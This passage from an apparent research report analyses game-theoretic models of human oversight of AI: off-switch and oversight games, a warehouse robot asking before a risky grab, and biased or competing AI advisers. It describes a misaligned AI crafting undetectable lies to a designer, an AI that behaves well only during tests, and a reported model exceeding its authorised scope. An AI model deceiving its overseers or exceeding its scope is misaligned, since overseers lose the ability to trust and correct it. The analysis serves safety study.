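The rule also ensures that better information never hurts the human or makes the robot bypass her, because the robot always asks and she alone decides. Seeing the full version number still raises her payoff from 1 to 7/6.

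*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds such a rule into the robot's goals. It gives asking so much weight that no gain from the task can outweigh it, so the robot always asks, regardless of what either player knows. According to the paper, this avoids the reversals Garber and colleagues found. The paper also proves that obeying the human and benefiting her are logically independent. In the File Deletion Game, a robot that runs every piece of code without asking still earns 1/2 on average, while one that always asks loses 1/2 on average if the human approves on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0.

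That paper's robot can also send messages, and it ranks truthfulness above success at the task. In the File Deletion Game, it could truthfully tell the human which code it had and then ask, for a payoff of 2, more than the 7/4 that the unrestricted robot earns by acting alone without communicating. When the human can understand what the robot knows, the robot doesn't have to choose between payoff and deference. The choice becomes hard when she can't, perhaps because the evidence is too long or technical for her to judge.

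In that case, a lot depends on how reliable the robot's private knowledge is. Suppose it sometimes mistakes modern code for legacy code. On version 2.0, asking makes no difference because the human would approve. On version 1.0, acting without asking gains 3 if the robot has read the code correctly and loses 5 if it has not, so it is better as long as fewer than 3/8 of the pieces of code the robot takes for legacy are modern. But if the loss from a crash were 100 instead of 5, the limit would be about 3%, and a robot that overestimated its accuracy would exceed it without noticing.

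I would keep the always-ask rule wherever a wrong action could do severe harm, since in these examples the rule sacrifices at most a known, modest gain. Where failure is harmless, as with legacy code on a new system, letting the robot act seems reasonable if somebody has checked how often it misreads the code.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice. Their game has one round and a rational human whom the robot can consult without penalty. They chose these ideal conditions partly to show that the difficulties do not depend on human error. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives both sides private information, but studies repeated play, where a robot's decision to ask can become evidence about how good its proposals are.

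## Asking as a signal when both sides hold private information

Garber and colleagues point out that a robot's question can itself inform the human. If she knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong, being asked is a warning. In July 2026, Yunjin Tong of Stanford published a model of whether she takes it as one. The model builds on *The Oversight Game*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, also of Stanford, released in October 2025.

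### Two choices at every step

Overman and Bayati start with a robot whose training is finished and cannot be changed. At each step, the robot either takes its planned action or asks the human, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the robot or oversee it.

| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Robot asks | The action goes ahead | She can replace the action or shut the robot down |

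The human can intervene only if the robot asks and she has chosen to oversee. She chooses without seeing whether it asks, because in practice people can't monitor every decision as it happens. What happens at one step affects the situation at the next, and a payoff t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Both players see the current situation and know both payoff functions, so neither has private information.

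The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, where the human always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the robot down, although the robot's option to switch itself off has no counterpart here. In the 2016 game, the robot asks because it doesn't know what the human wants, whereas here it asks because it has learned from experience that certain actions lead to penalties.

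### The guarantee and its conditions

The main theorem is about a robot that switches from asking to acting in one situation. If this change does not lower the robot's own payoff, then under two conditions it does not lower the human's payoff either.

The first condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function of both players' policies, called the potential. The simplest example is a shared-payoff game, where the payoff is the potential. In general, each player's payoff is the potential plus a term that the player's own policy cannot affect.

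The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, requires that the human's remainder does not fall when the robot switches from asking to acting. Roughly, being asked must not in itself benefit her.

The robot's gain from switching equals the change in the potential, so the potential does not fall. The human's gain equals that change plus the change in her remainder, and neither change is negative.

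This also shows that the second condition is a strong assumption. The change in her remainder is her gain minus the robot's gain, so the condition requires that she gain at least as much as the robot whenever it switches to acting. The theorem then follows almost immediately, but whether she gains that much is in doubt when the robot's goals might conflict with hers. Overman and Bayati describe one version with separate payoffs that meets the condition, but only by assuming that the robot's action is worth at least as much to her as to the robot.

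They mostly recommend giving both players the same payoff, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If each player's payoff at each step is only within κ of a shared payoff, a switch that benefits the robot can lower the human's total payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 400, which is eight times the penalty for an unsafe action in their first simulation, so the limit is useful only if κ is very small.

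### When neither player moves first

The theorem takes the human's policy as given, which leaves open whether the two policies are any good together. In the simulation, an unsafe action costs 50, asking costs 0.1 and overseeing costs 0.05. Suppose that the robot's next action is unsafe, that both players know this, and that she would replace it with a safe one. Leaving later steps aside, the shared payoffs are:

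| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts | −50 | −50.05 |
| Robot asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The best pair of moves is for the robot to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the robot to act and the human to trust, because a robot that asks a trusting human loses 0.1, and a human who oversees a robot that never asks loses 0.05. When the robot acts instead of asking a trusting human, both players gain 0.1, as the theorem requires, but the unsafe action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati prove that the best equilibrium is safe and uses no more oversight than safety requires, but their learning method is only guaranteed to find an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one.

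In the simulations, a robot first learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. A random quarter of the open squares was then put off limits. The simulated human knew which moves were safe but not which ones led to the goal, so she replaced each unsafe move with a random safe one. Over 10,000 rounds of training, violations fell to zero, and the robot still reached its goal, though by a less efficient route.

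A revised version of the paper tests language models on office and household tasks, with one fine-tuned copy of a model as the robot and another as the human. Across ten successful runs, the robot asked at 99.2% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

In one task, the robot has to give party guests access to a smart lock, but the user has not said exactly who was invited or when access should end. Never asking has an expected payoff of −32, and asking at every step about −18. The paper gives +21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but this figure subtracts 6 for oversight in total, while the others subtract 6 for each supervised step. Calculated the same way as the others, the payoff for selective asking is about 10.5, still well above the other two.

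These players may have avoided the bad equilibrium because the language models were already asking and overseeing at about 85% of the risky steps when training began. They also had an easier problem than many real supervisors, since both read the same description of each step. The human could see for herself that the user had given no end time.

### The broken bracket

Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps these four moves, but the human privately knows her values and the robot privately knows how good its proposal is.

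The main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors can detect whether the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed. The operator who supervises it has no background in robotics and can't see the bracket from the floor, but she knows what each outcome is worth to her.

| Outcome | Value to her | Probability if the rack is sound | Probability if it is not |
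|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The robot drops the item | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick, with instability later | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and the operator knows the values, so neither can calculate the grab's average value alone. It is +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not.

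The two players share a payoff and a common prior. The prior gives a probability of 0.30 that the rack is dangerous and 0.5 that the operator is *careful*, meaning that she has the values in the table. Otherwise she is *relaxed* and would be no worse off for the grab even with a bad bracket (perhaps because she cares only about speed), so she would never stop it. Asking costs 100 and overseeing is free. (Tong describes the off-switch game as the case with only one type of human. It should be the case with only one type of *robot*, since the human's type is what the robot doesn't know in the 2016 game.)

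Suppose that the rack is dangerous and the operator is careful. Before the robot does anything, she expects the grab to be worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49

If she learns nothing from the robot's question, she will therefore let the grab go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it grabs without asking, because asking would lower the shared payoff by 100 without changing her decision. The shared payoff is then −840 on average.

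Now suppose the human and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the rack is dangerous. When the robot asks, the human's probability of danger rises from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the grab. The payoff is −100 instead of −840.

When the robot has found the fault but doesn't know which type of operator it has, asking lowers the payoff by 100 and has a 0.5 chance of preventing a loss of 840, for an expected gain of 420 − 100 = 320. The rack is dangerous 30% of the time, so this understanding is worth 0.30 × 320 = 96 on average. All of the gain comes from careful operators, whose average payoff rises from 49 to 271. Relaxed operators lose 30 on average because they have to answer questions they don't need.

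Tong argues that software has the same problem. A coding agent might find a hidden bug that a planned change would expose, while the chief executive who has to approve the change cannot read the code.

### The two thresholds

A careful operator who learns nothing from the question stops the grab only if she expects it to do harm. If q is her probability that the rack is dangerous, this means

(1 − q) × 430 < q × 840

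which is true when q is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. This is the level of prior suspicion at which she would stop the grab without any warning from the robot. At 0.30, she is just below it.

The robot's threshold concerns the operator's values. Let b be its probability that she is careful. A robot that has found the fault, and expects her to understand the question, gains by asking if

b × 840 > 100

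so b has to be above 100/840, or about 0.12. Below that, she would so rarely want to stop the grab that the question isn't worth its cost. In the example b is 0.5, which is comfortably above the threshold. (If overseeing also had a cost, c, the thresholds would be (430 + c)/1,270 and 100/(840 − c), so both would rise.)

When she understands the question, q does not affect whether the robot should ask. The average gain is q × (840b − 100), where q is how often the warning is needed and the sign of the part in brackets determines whether to give it. Even if only 1% of racks were dangerous, the robot should still ask about those, for an average gain of 3.2.

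When the human ignores what the question implies, the robot asks only if q is above 0.34 and b is above 0.12. The cases where b is above 0.12 but q is not above 0.34 form what Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm. In these cases, the robot knows that the grab is dangerous and would gain by being stopped, but it can't get her to stop it.

An operator can therefore do better by being too pessimistic. Suppose she wrongly put the danger at 0.40 and the robot knew this. She would then stop any grab it asked about, so the robot would ask only about dangerous ones, and a careful operator's average payoff would again be 271 instead of 49. Her pessimism would do no harm, because the robot doesn't need her permission when the rack is sound.

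### Why a shared payoff is not enough

The robot and the operator want the same thing, so the robot has no reason to deceive her, but she still needs to know what its question means. Tong assumes a "myopic" human who draws no conclusion from being asked, perhaps because nobody has explained the convention or because the interface doesn't present the question as a warning. The harm in the example comes from this failure to draw a conclusion, and correcting that alone would prevent it.

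The same thing could happen in equilibrium to an operator who reasons carefully. If the robot never asks, Bayes' rule does not determine what the operator should believe after a question, just as it did not determine beliefs after a price cut in the bakers' game when no owner ever cut her prices. The operator may keep her belief at 0.30 and approve the grab, in which case the robot is right never to ask.

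But this equilibrium is hard to defend. A robot that knows the rack is sound loses at least 100 by asking, whatever the operator does, while one that knows the rack is dangerous gains by asking if she then stops the grab. Only a robot that has found a fault therefore has a reason to ask, and an operator who thought this through would believe the first question she received. Soft bakers, by contrast, had a motive to imitate tough ones.

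The cost of asking helps because it gives a robot with a sound rack a reason to keep quiet even if she would ignore the question. Economists have studied both free and costly signals of this kind, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces that work back to Harsanyi's games of incomplete information. The robot sends the signal here, whereas the human sent it in Benavoli and colleagues' risotto game.

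An operator would have better grounds for disbelief if the robot asked too often. Suppose it asks about every dangerous rack and also about a fraction x of the sound ones. After a question, a careful operator stops the grab if

0.30 × 840 > 0.70 × x × 430

which is true as long as x is below about 84%. So she should keep treating the question as a warning even if there are many false alarms. But each false alarm loses 100, plus another 430 if she is careful and stops a good grab. Once x exceeds about 44%, the players would do better on average if the robot never asked.

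At x = 1 the robot always asks, so the question carries no information. The operator's estimate goes back to 0.30 and she approves everything, so the players lose 100 each time and prevent no accidents. In Garber and colleagues' examples, a rule that the robot must always ask protects people with only a modest loss in payoff, but here the rule is useless unless the robot can also tell the operator what it has found.

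Tong recommends designing the interface so that people can trust what a question means, or keeping questions rare enough to be informative. A message that the bracket has partly collapsed would inform people more directly than a question, but in this model the robot can only ask or not ask.

### Learning from accidents

Even a myopic operator can learn from experience. In the repeated version, the robot makes the same proposal, of fixed quality, every round. The operator sees each outcome and revises her probability of danger.

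In the warehouse this takes one grab. If the rack is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the first grab topples the stack or drops the item. Neither can happen with a sound rack, so either one makes her certain of the danger. The other 10% of the time she sees a normal pick, which is twice as likely with a dangerous rack as with a sound one, so her probability that the rack is dangerous rises to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.035), or about 0.46. In both cases her probability is now above 0.34, and she will stop the next grab if the robot asks. The failure therefore lasts one round, with an average loss of 840.

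Learning takes longer when good and bad proposals have similar results. Tong measures her belief by its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Each outcome changes this by the logarithm of a ratio, namely the outcome's probability if the proposal is bad divided by its probability if the proposal is good. Let η be the average change per round when the proposal is bad, M the largest possible upward change, and L the distance from her starting belief to the threshold. If every outcome is possible in both cases, the expected number of rounds until she crosses the threshold is between

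L/η and (L + M)/η

Suppose a serious incident follows 30% of grabs from a dangerous rack and 20% of grabs from a sound one, and the payoffs keep the averages at −840 and +430. Then η is about 0.028 and M about 0.41. An operator who starts at 0.30 needs between 6 and 21 rounds on average. An operator who starts at 0.01 needs between 139 and 154, and by then the expected losses exceed 116,000.

Throughout this time the robot knows that its proposal is bad, but it keeps acting because the operator would ignore a question. The operator has to learn from the damage that the proposal is bad. Learning this way may be tolerable when the damage is dropped boxes, but it doesn't help if the first accident is irreversible.

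### Signals believed one round late

The robot can instead start asking immediately whenever its proposal is bad. Tong assumes that the operator responds one round late. When the first question arrives, the operator has already decided to trust the robot, so the grab goes ahead, but from the next round on she treats the question as proof of danger. With a careful operator, the first round is worth −840 − 100 = −940 on average, and each later round is worth −100 instead of −840.

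The robot pays 100 in every round, and if she is careful it saves 840 in every round but the first. Asking is therefore better than acting forever if

b × γ × 840 > 100

This raises the robot's threshold from 0.12 to 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 when γ = 0.9, because the robot takes the loss from asking the first question before it receives the benefit. At b = 0.5, a robot with a bad proposal gains 2,780 on average over all rounds.

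That gain is relative to a weak baseline, a robot that acts forever and never lets the operator stop it. In the warehouse, the outcome of the first grab is warning enough. A robot that acted in the first round and asked from the second round on would do just as well and save the first 100. An early question is more useful in the slower example, where it replaces an expected 6 to 21 harmful rounds with one.

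As Tong acknowledges, the evaluated policy is also wasteful because the robot keeps asking relaxed operators, who always say yes. The robot could instead learn an operator's type from her reply in the second round, because once she believes the signal, she stops the grab if she is careful and allows it if she is relaxed. If the robot then stopped asking relaxed operators, the threshold for b would fall from about 0.13 to about 0.03.

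### Open problems in the two-sided model

Tong does not prove which policy is best over many rounds. The two repairs have been analyzed separately, and nobody has worked out when a robot should switch from one to the other or whether the best policy has simple thresholds like those for a single round.

The threshold results also assume that the operator's type is independent of the rack's condition. This would fail if, for example, a warehouse assigned its most careful operators to its oldest racks. In a single round with a signal the operator understands, correcting for this only requires redefining b as the probability that she is careful *given* that the rack is dangerous. The correction is harder over repeated rounds, because each player's own type is evidence about the other's.

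Each round starts afresh, so a toppled stack does not block the aisle in the next round, and a robot that the operator has stopped is available again immediately. Allowing for lasting damage would probably strengthen the case for an early warning, but Tong does not solve that version of the game. The model assumes either that operators understand the robot's signal or that they ignore it. Experiments would have to establish how real operators interpret a robot's questions.

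## A human who does not know what the robot wants

In all the games so far, the robot has tried to do what is best for the human, even when it was wrong about what that was. Nature drew her preferences, her reliability or the facts of the case, but never the robot's goals. Now suppose that Nature draws those goals too, and that the human must decide how far to rely on a robot that may want something other than what is best for her. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

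### A conflict that information cannot settle

The anti-rational human's payoff only represented mistakes, and nobody gained when she let the robot throw away her insulin. Suppose instead that the care robot's maker earns a commission on groceries and has built the robot to clear out the fridge as often as it can. The maker now gains when the robot throws away good food. Even if the owner were perfectly rational and the robot knew exactly what she wanted, they would still be in conflict. Aumann's theorem doesn't help, because it is about beliefs, and their goals would still differ.

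The robot's advice also becomes less useful. Suppose that only the robot can see into the fridge, and that the owner decides whether to follow its recommendation. Half of all clear-outs are good for her (+10) and half are bad (−20). An aligned robot, meaning one that shares her goals, recommends only the good ones. A commission robot recommends all of them. If m is the probability that she has a commission robot, following every recommendation is worth

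0.5 × 10 − m × 0.5 × 20 = 5 − 10m

Ignoring the robot gives the human a payoff of 0, so she should follow its advice only if m is below 1/2. At m = 0.6, she should ignore it. An aligned robot is then useless to her even though it always tells the truth, because a commission robot would have said the same thing.

### Choosing what the AI can see

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how a person can get some benefit from an AI that might be working against her. Their example is a designer who must decide which patients should receive a risky heart treatment. She knows what share of patients need it, p, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The game has three steps:

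1. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups, such as a pattern in their heartbeats. She knows the size of each group but not how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.
2. The AI, which knows the true relation, reports what share of each group needs treatment.
3. She treats every group for which the reported share is at least half.

An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to minimize the human's payoff and can lie, but the shares it reports must be consistent with p, or she would catch it.

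Fudenberg and Liang calculate two payoffs for each attribute. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attribute is as useful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the attribute gives it the greatest opportunity to do harm. The designer weights the worst case by α and the best case by 1 − α.

The simplest case is when p is below 1/3. Suppose that 30% of patients need treatment and 10% of all patients have the attribute. At best, everyone in that group needs treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.1 per patient. At worst, nobody in the group needs it and the AI claims that they all do, for a payoff of −0.1. A misaligned AI can't persuade her to treat the other 90%. It would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is 45% of all patients, and she knows that only 30% do.

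In general, an attribute that picks out a share q of the patients, where q is at most p, has a best case of q and a worst case of −q. Its value to the designer is

(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q

If α is below 1/2, she should set q equal to p, which lets an aligned AI identify every patient who needs treatment. If α is above 1/2, she should tell the AI nothing, which guarantees her a payoff of 0. A designer who could not accept an average loss of more than 0.1 would choose q = 0.1.

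That limit also restricts an aligned AI. With the right attribute, it might be able to identify all the patients who need treatment, but at q = 0.1 it can get treatment for only a third of them. The designer withholds that attribute because a misaligned AI could use it against her.

### A lie that the designer cannot detect

A misaligned AI can do more harm if p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose that 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An aligned AI would report this, and the designer's payoff would be 0.4. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, this report is consistent with the overall rate the designer knows. She treats everyone in the larger group,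 and her payoff is −0.6.

She can prevent this lie by choosing an attribute that picks out slightly less than 20% of patients. Claiming that half of the others needed treatment would then imply a total above 40%. Fudenberg and Liang call this choice a hedge. Its payoffs are close to 0.2 and −0.2.

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that picks out 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
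| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

If the designer knows that the need for treatment differs between groups, such as age groups, she should make this choice separately for each group. Hedging is most attractive where she is fairly sure what to do. In a group where 65% need treatment, she should start to hedge once α exceeds 1/8. Where 52% need it, she should wait until α is about 0.48, because a hedge would let the AI separate only 4% of the patients from the rest.

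The designer can do better still if she knows something about how informative an attribute could be. The best kind for her could prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. Suppose that p is 0.3, α is 1/2, and she can find an attribute for which at least 16% of every group must need treatment. If it picks out 16% of patients, the best case is about 0.16 but the worst case is only −0.11, because even if the AI lies, she will treat some patients who need it. With unrestricted attributes, this designer would have gained nothing on average from the AI. If she can freely choose the minimum share of every group that must need treatment, she should keep using the AI until α reaches about 0.71.

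The two extreme cases differ in how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, as well as in whether the AI is aligned. So α doesn't reflect only the probability that the AI is misaligned, which is one interpretation Fudenberg and Liang suggest. If 30% of patients need treatment and an attribute that picks out 10% of all patients is irrelevant, an aligned AI adds nothing, and a misaligned one can cause a loss of 0.04 instead of 0.1. A designer who knew how likely the AI was to be misaligned would still have to judge how useful the attribute was.

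The misaligned type is also extreme, because its goals are the exact opposite of the designer's. The commission robot's goals only partly conflict with the owner's, since it wants as many clear-outs as possible and half of those are good for the owner. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs and repeated interaction for future work.

### Several advisers with different goals

A person who cannot find an aligned AI might instead consult several that are misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) gives conditions under which this works as well as consulting an aligned one.

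They use the example of a doctor who consults AIs built by drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but it also prefers its own company's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and exactly one is right for each patient. The payoffs, invented for this report, are as follows.

| Outcome | Doctor | AI of company A | AI of company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prescribes A, and A is right | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
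| She prescribes A, and B is right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| She prescribes B, and B is right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| She prescribes B, and A is right | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Neither AI is trustworthy. Company A's AI prefers that the doctor prescribe A even when B is right, because it then gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. But the two AIs' biases cancel out, so the average of their payoffs equals the doctor's payoff in every row.

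Collina and colleagues call this property market alignment. It requires weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a the human might take and every state of the world y. Here Uᵢ is the payoff of AI number i, u is the human's payoff, and ε is the largest error that remains after the averaging. In the example, both weights are 1/2, and c and ε are 0.

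Each company first decides how its AI will respond in any conversation. The doctor sees these rules, tests the AIs, and picks the one that would serve her best. Nature then draws a patient. The doctor consults her chosen AI and writes a prescription. Every company, including those whose AIs she rejected, receives a payoff that depends on the prescription.

Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium between the companies, the doctor expects at least as much as she would get from a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. The proof is by contradiction:

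- Suppose that she expects less than this. Any company could then switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use, and she would pick its AI.
- In an equilibrium, no company gains by switching. So each company's payoff with aligned advice is no higher than its payoff in the equilibrium.
- This must also hold for the weighted average of the companies' payoffs. But that average is within ε of her own payoff, apart from the constant c, so aligned advice could raise her payoff by at most 2ε, which contradicts the first step.

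For example, suppose the two drugs are equally likely to be right, only the AIs can tell which one is, and each AI always recommends its own company's drug. The advice is useless, so the doctor gets 0.5 on average whatever she does. If she prescribes A, company B gets 0.2. Company B could raise its payoff to 0.7 by making its AI honest, because she would then use that AI. If both AIs are honest, the doctor gets 0.7, as much as from an aligned AI, and neither company can gain by making its AI dishonest because she would use the other company's AI.

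The same guarantee holds if she consults all the AIs about each patient, provided that a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her which action was best. A further result covers a doctor who sometimes chooses a worse action, as long as she reports her beliefs honestly to the AIs and they can give her good estimates of each action's value.

### Where competition fails

The doctor needs to know how each AI will behave, and it has to keep behaving that way, but she doesn't need to know the companies' goals or the weights. The model meets this requirement by having each company commit to a rule before she chooses, which Collina and colleagues compare to fixing a model's weights and deploying it. If company A could update its AI after she had signed a contract, the AI would go back to recommending A for every patient, and she would be back at 0.5. An AI that behaved well only during tests would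 cause the same problem.

Adding more AIs helps only if they have different biases. Suppose both AIs have the payoffs of company A's AI, which favours drug A. The smallest possible ε is then 0.3, and the doctor's guarantee falls to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 she could get without advice. Competition also can't help if all the AIs are of the misaligned type in *Friend or Foe*, because no average of goals opposed to hers is close to her own.

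Collina and colleagues used language models to test whether real AIs' biases cancel out. In one experiment, a model with a fixed prompt played the human and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The same model, given 100 reworded versions of the prompt, played the AIs. In another, the AIs rated films and the target was the average rating by real viewers. With all 100 AIs, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI for the moral scenarios, and about 71% lower for the films. A simple average did poorly, and for the films it was worse than the best single AI. Weighting had similar benefits when the AIs had six distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, and when the targets were real people's answers to opinion surveys.

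These results make it plausible that a mixture of AIs can be closer to a person's values than any one of them. But they don't establish market alignment in the sense the theorem requires. There, ε is the largest error over all actions and states, and the mean squared error can be small even if the mixture is badly wrong about a few cases.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition in a simplified version of the game, where the AIs repeatedly switched to their best replies. The human's payoff in the resulting equilibria was always at least as high as the theory predicted, and sometimes much higher.

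### When help makes the human worse off

Even an AI that is fully on the human's side can harm her if she has an opponent who reacts to its presence. In the games with a shared payoff, better information never lowered the payoff of the best pair of policies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can when there is an opponent.

In the example, the human is a defender facing an attacker. The state of the world is A or B with equal probability, and neither player knows which. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

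| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| She guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| She declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| She guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, she would be wrong half the time. Guessing is then worth −4 if the attacker plays L and −3 if he plays R, so she declines to guess. The attacker expects this and plays R, which gives him 1 instead of 0 and gives her 3.

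An AI now joins the game. It knows the state, can tell her privately, and aims to maximize her payoff. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess gives her a payoff 1 higher than declining, so the AI always tells her the state. The attacker knows this, so he expects a correct guess and plays L, which lowers her payoff to 2.

She is worse off because the attacker knows she has a well-informed adviser. If he didn't know about the AI, he would still play R, and its advice would raise her payoff to 4. Neither she nor the AI has made a mistake. Once the attacker has chosen L, ignoring the AI's advice would lower her payoff further, to 1.

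The AI could avoid the harm by committing in advance to say nothing, if the attacker could see that the commitment was binding. He would then play R, and she would get 3 again. A non-binding promise would not work. If the attacker believed it and played R, the AI could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it. The attacker can work this out, so he doesn't believe the promise.

A more flexible commitment would be better for her than silence. Suppose the AI commits to telling her the state with probability x, and the attacker knows x but not whether it has told her this time. His expected payoff is x from L and 1 − x from R, so he plays R as long as x is below 1/2. Her average payoff is then 3 + x. She does best when the AI is bound to withhold the state slightly more than half the time, which gives her almost 3.5.

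### What silence reveals

Mattsson and colleagues give a second example, in which the AI can speak only in public and can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which, but the attacker does not. Her payoff is again listed first.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
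| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so he launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

An AI that wants to help a strong defender will prove her strength, because the attacker then leaves her alone and her payoff rises to 3. But this lets the attacker infer that a defender whose AI stays silent is weak, and he launches a major attack that leaves her with −10. The defender's payoff averages (3 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3.5 across the two types. If the AI had bound itself to silence before it knew her type, she would still get 2 either way, which is 1 less for a strong defender but 12 more for a weak one.

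In Tong's warehouse, the operator learned from the robot's silence that the rack was sound, which helped them both, but here an attacker learns from silence that the defender is vulnerable.

The main theorem is about an AI that cannot tell defenders from attackers, so both can read any advice it gives. It applies to zero-sum games in which the players cannot always work out their best strategies alone. Mattsson and colleagues prove that if the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, it also lets the attacker find his. This holds provided that he can compute at least as much as she can and can solve the systems of linear equations used to work out the best attack from the best defence.

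A small example with hidden information shows the effect of shared advice. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and they split it if they choose the same place, even if it is the wrong one. Each expects 1/2 without advice. If an AI told only the defender where the treasure was, she would expect 3/4. If it told both players, they would both go there and get 1/2 each, as before.

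Public advice can still favour the defender if the AI chooses which situations to reveal. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation can guarantee a win, and in the other two, an attacker who knows it can. Each side wins half the time whether the AI always reveals the situation or never does. But if the AI reveals only the situations that favour the defender, she wins 3/4 of the time. This policy doesn't need a binding commitment, because the AI has no incentive to reveal a situation when doing so would guarantee the defender's loss.

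### When the robot faces the opponent

Besides the game with two cooperating robots, Dable-Heath and colleagues study one in which a robot defends a computer network against an adversary. The adversary chooses between two moves. The robot also has two moves, but it can ask the human to choose for it. The robot is unsure of the payoffs and doesn't see the adversary's move. The human knows both, and she picks the better reply with probability r.

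The robot asks if doing so is worth more than either of its own two moves, averaged over the possible payoffs and the adversary's possible moves. Suppose that the adversary always makes its first move, and that the robot considers two sets of payoffs equally likely:

| | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makes its first move | 4 | 2 |
| Robot makes its second move | 2 | 3 |

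The first move is worth 3 on average and the second 2.5. If the robot asks the human, it gets 3.5 on average when she is right and 2 when she is wrong. If she is right with probability r, asking is worth 2 + 1.5r on average, which is more than the first move's 3 when r is above 2/3.

As in the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to ask a human who is always right whenever it is really unsure which move is better, and it never gains by asking one who is right no more than half the time. On average over many pairs of games, the less certain the robot is of the payoffs, the more human error it will tolerate. With three moves instead of two, it asks over a smaller range of beliefs.

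So far, the adversary is little more than another source of uncertainty, because Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that it does not know about the human. It plays as if it faced only the robot, and nothing the robot learns from the human can change the adversary's behaviour. This assumption seems realistic for a simple automated attack, but a skilled attacker might well find out that a network has human supervisors.

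Mattsson and colleagues' result about a helpful AI can also apply to a helpful human, if the adversary knows about the human. Suppose the robot takes the defender's place in their first game and can ask a perfectly reliable human whether the state is A or B. Whichever move the adversary makes, the robot gets 1 more by asking than by declining to guess, so it asks. An adversary that expects this plays L, and the robot gets 2. Without the human, it would have got 3.

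In this game, the robot defers to a human who is always right, yet both would be better off if she could not answer. The loss of 1 in this example does not justify removing her, since a robot without supervision may do far more harm if its own goals or beliefs are wrong. A designer might keep attackers from learning when the robot can consult her, or commit in advance to a rule that limits how often it does so. But such a rule would have to let her switch the robot off, because a designer who is unsure of the robot's goals needs the off switch even when the robot does not need her advice.
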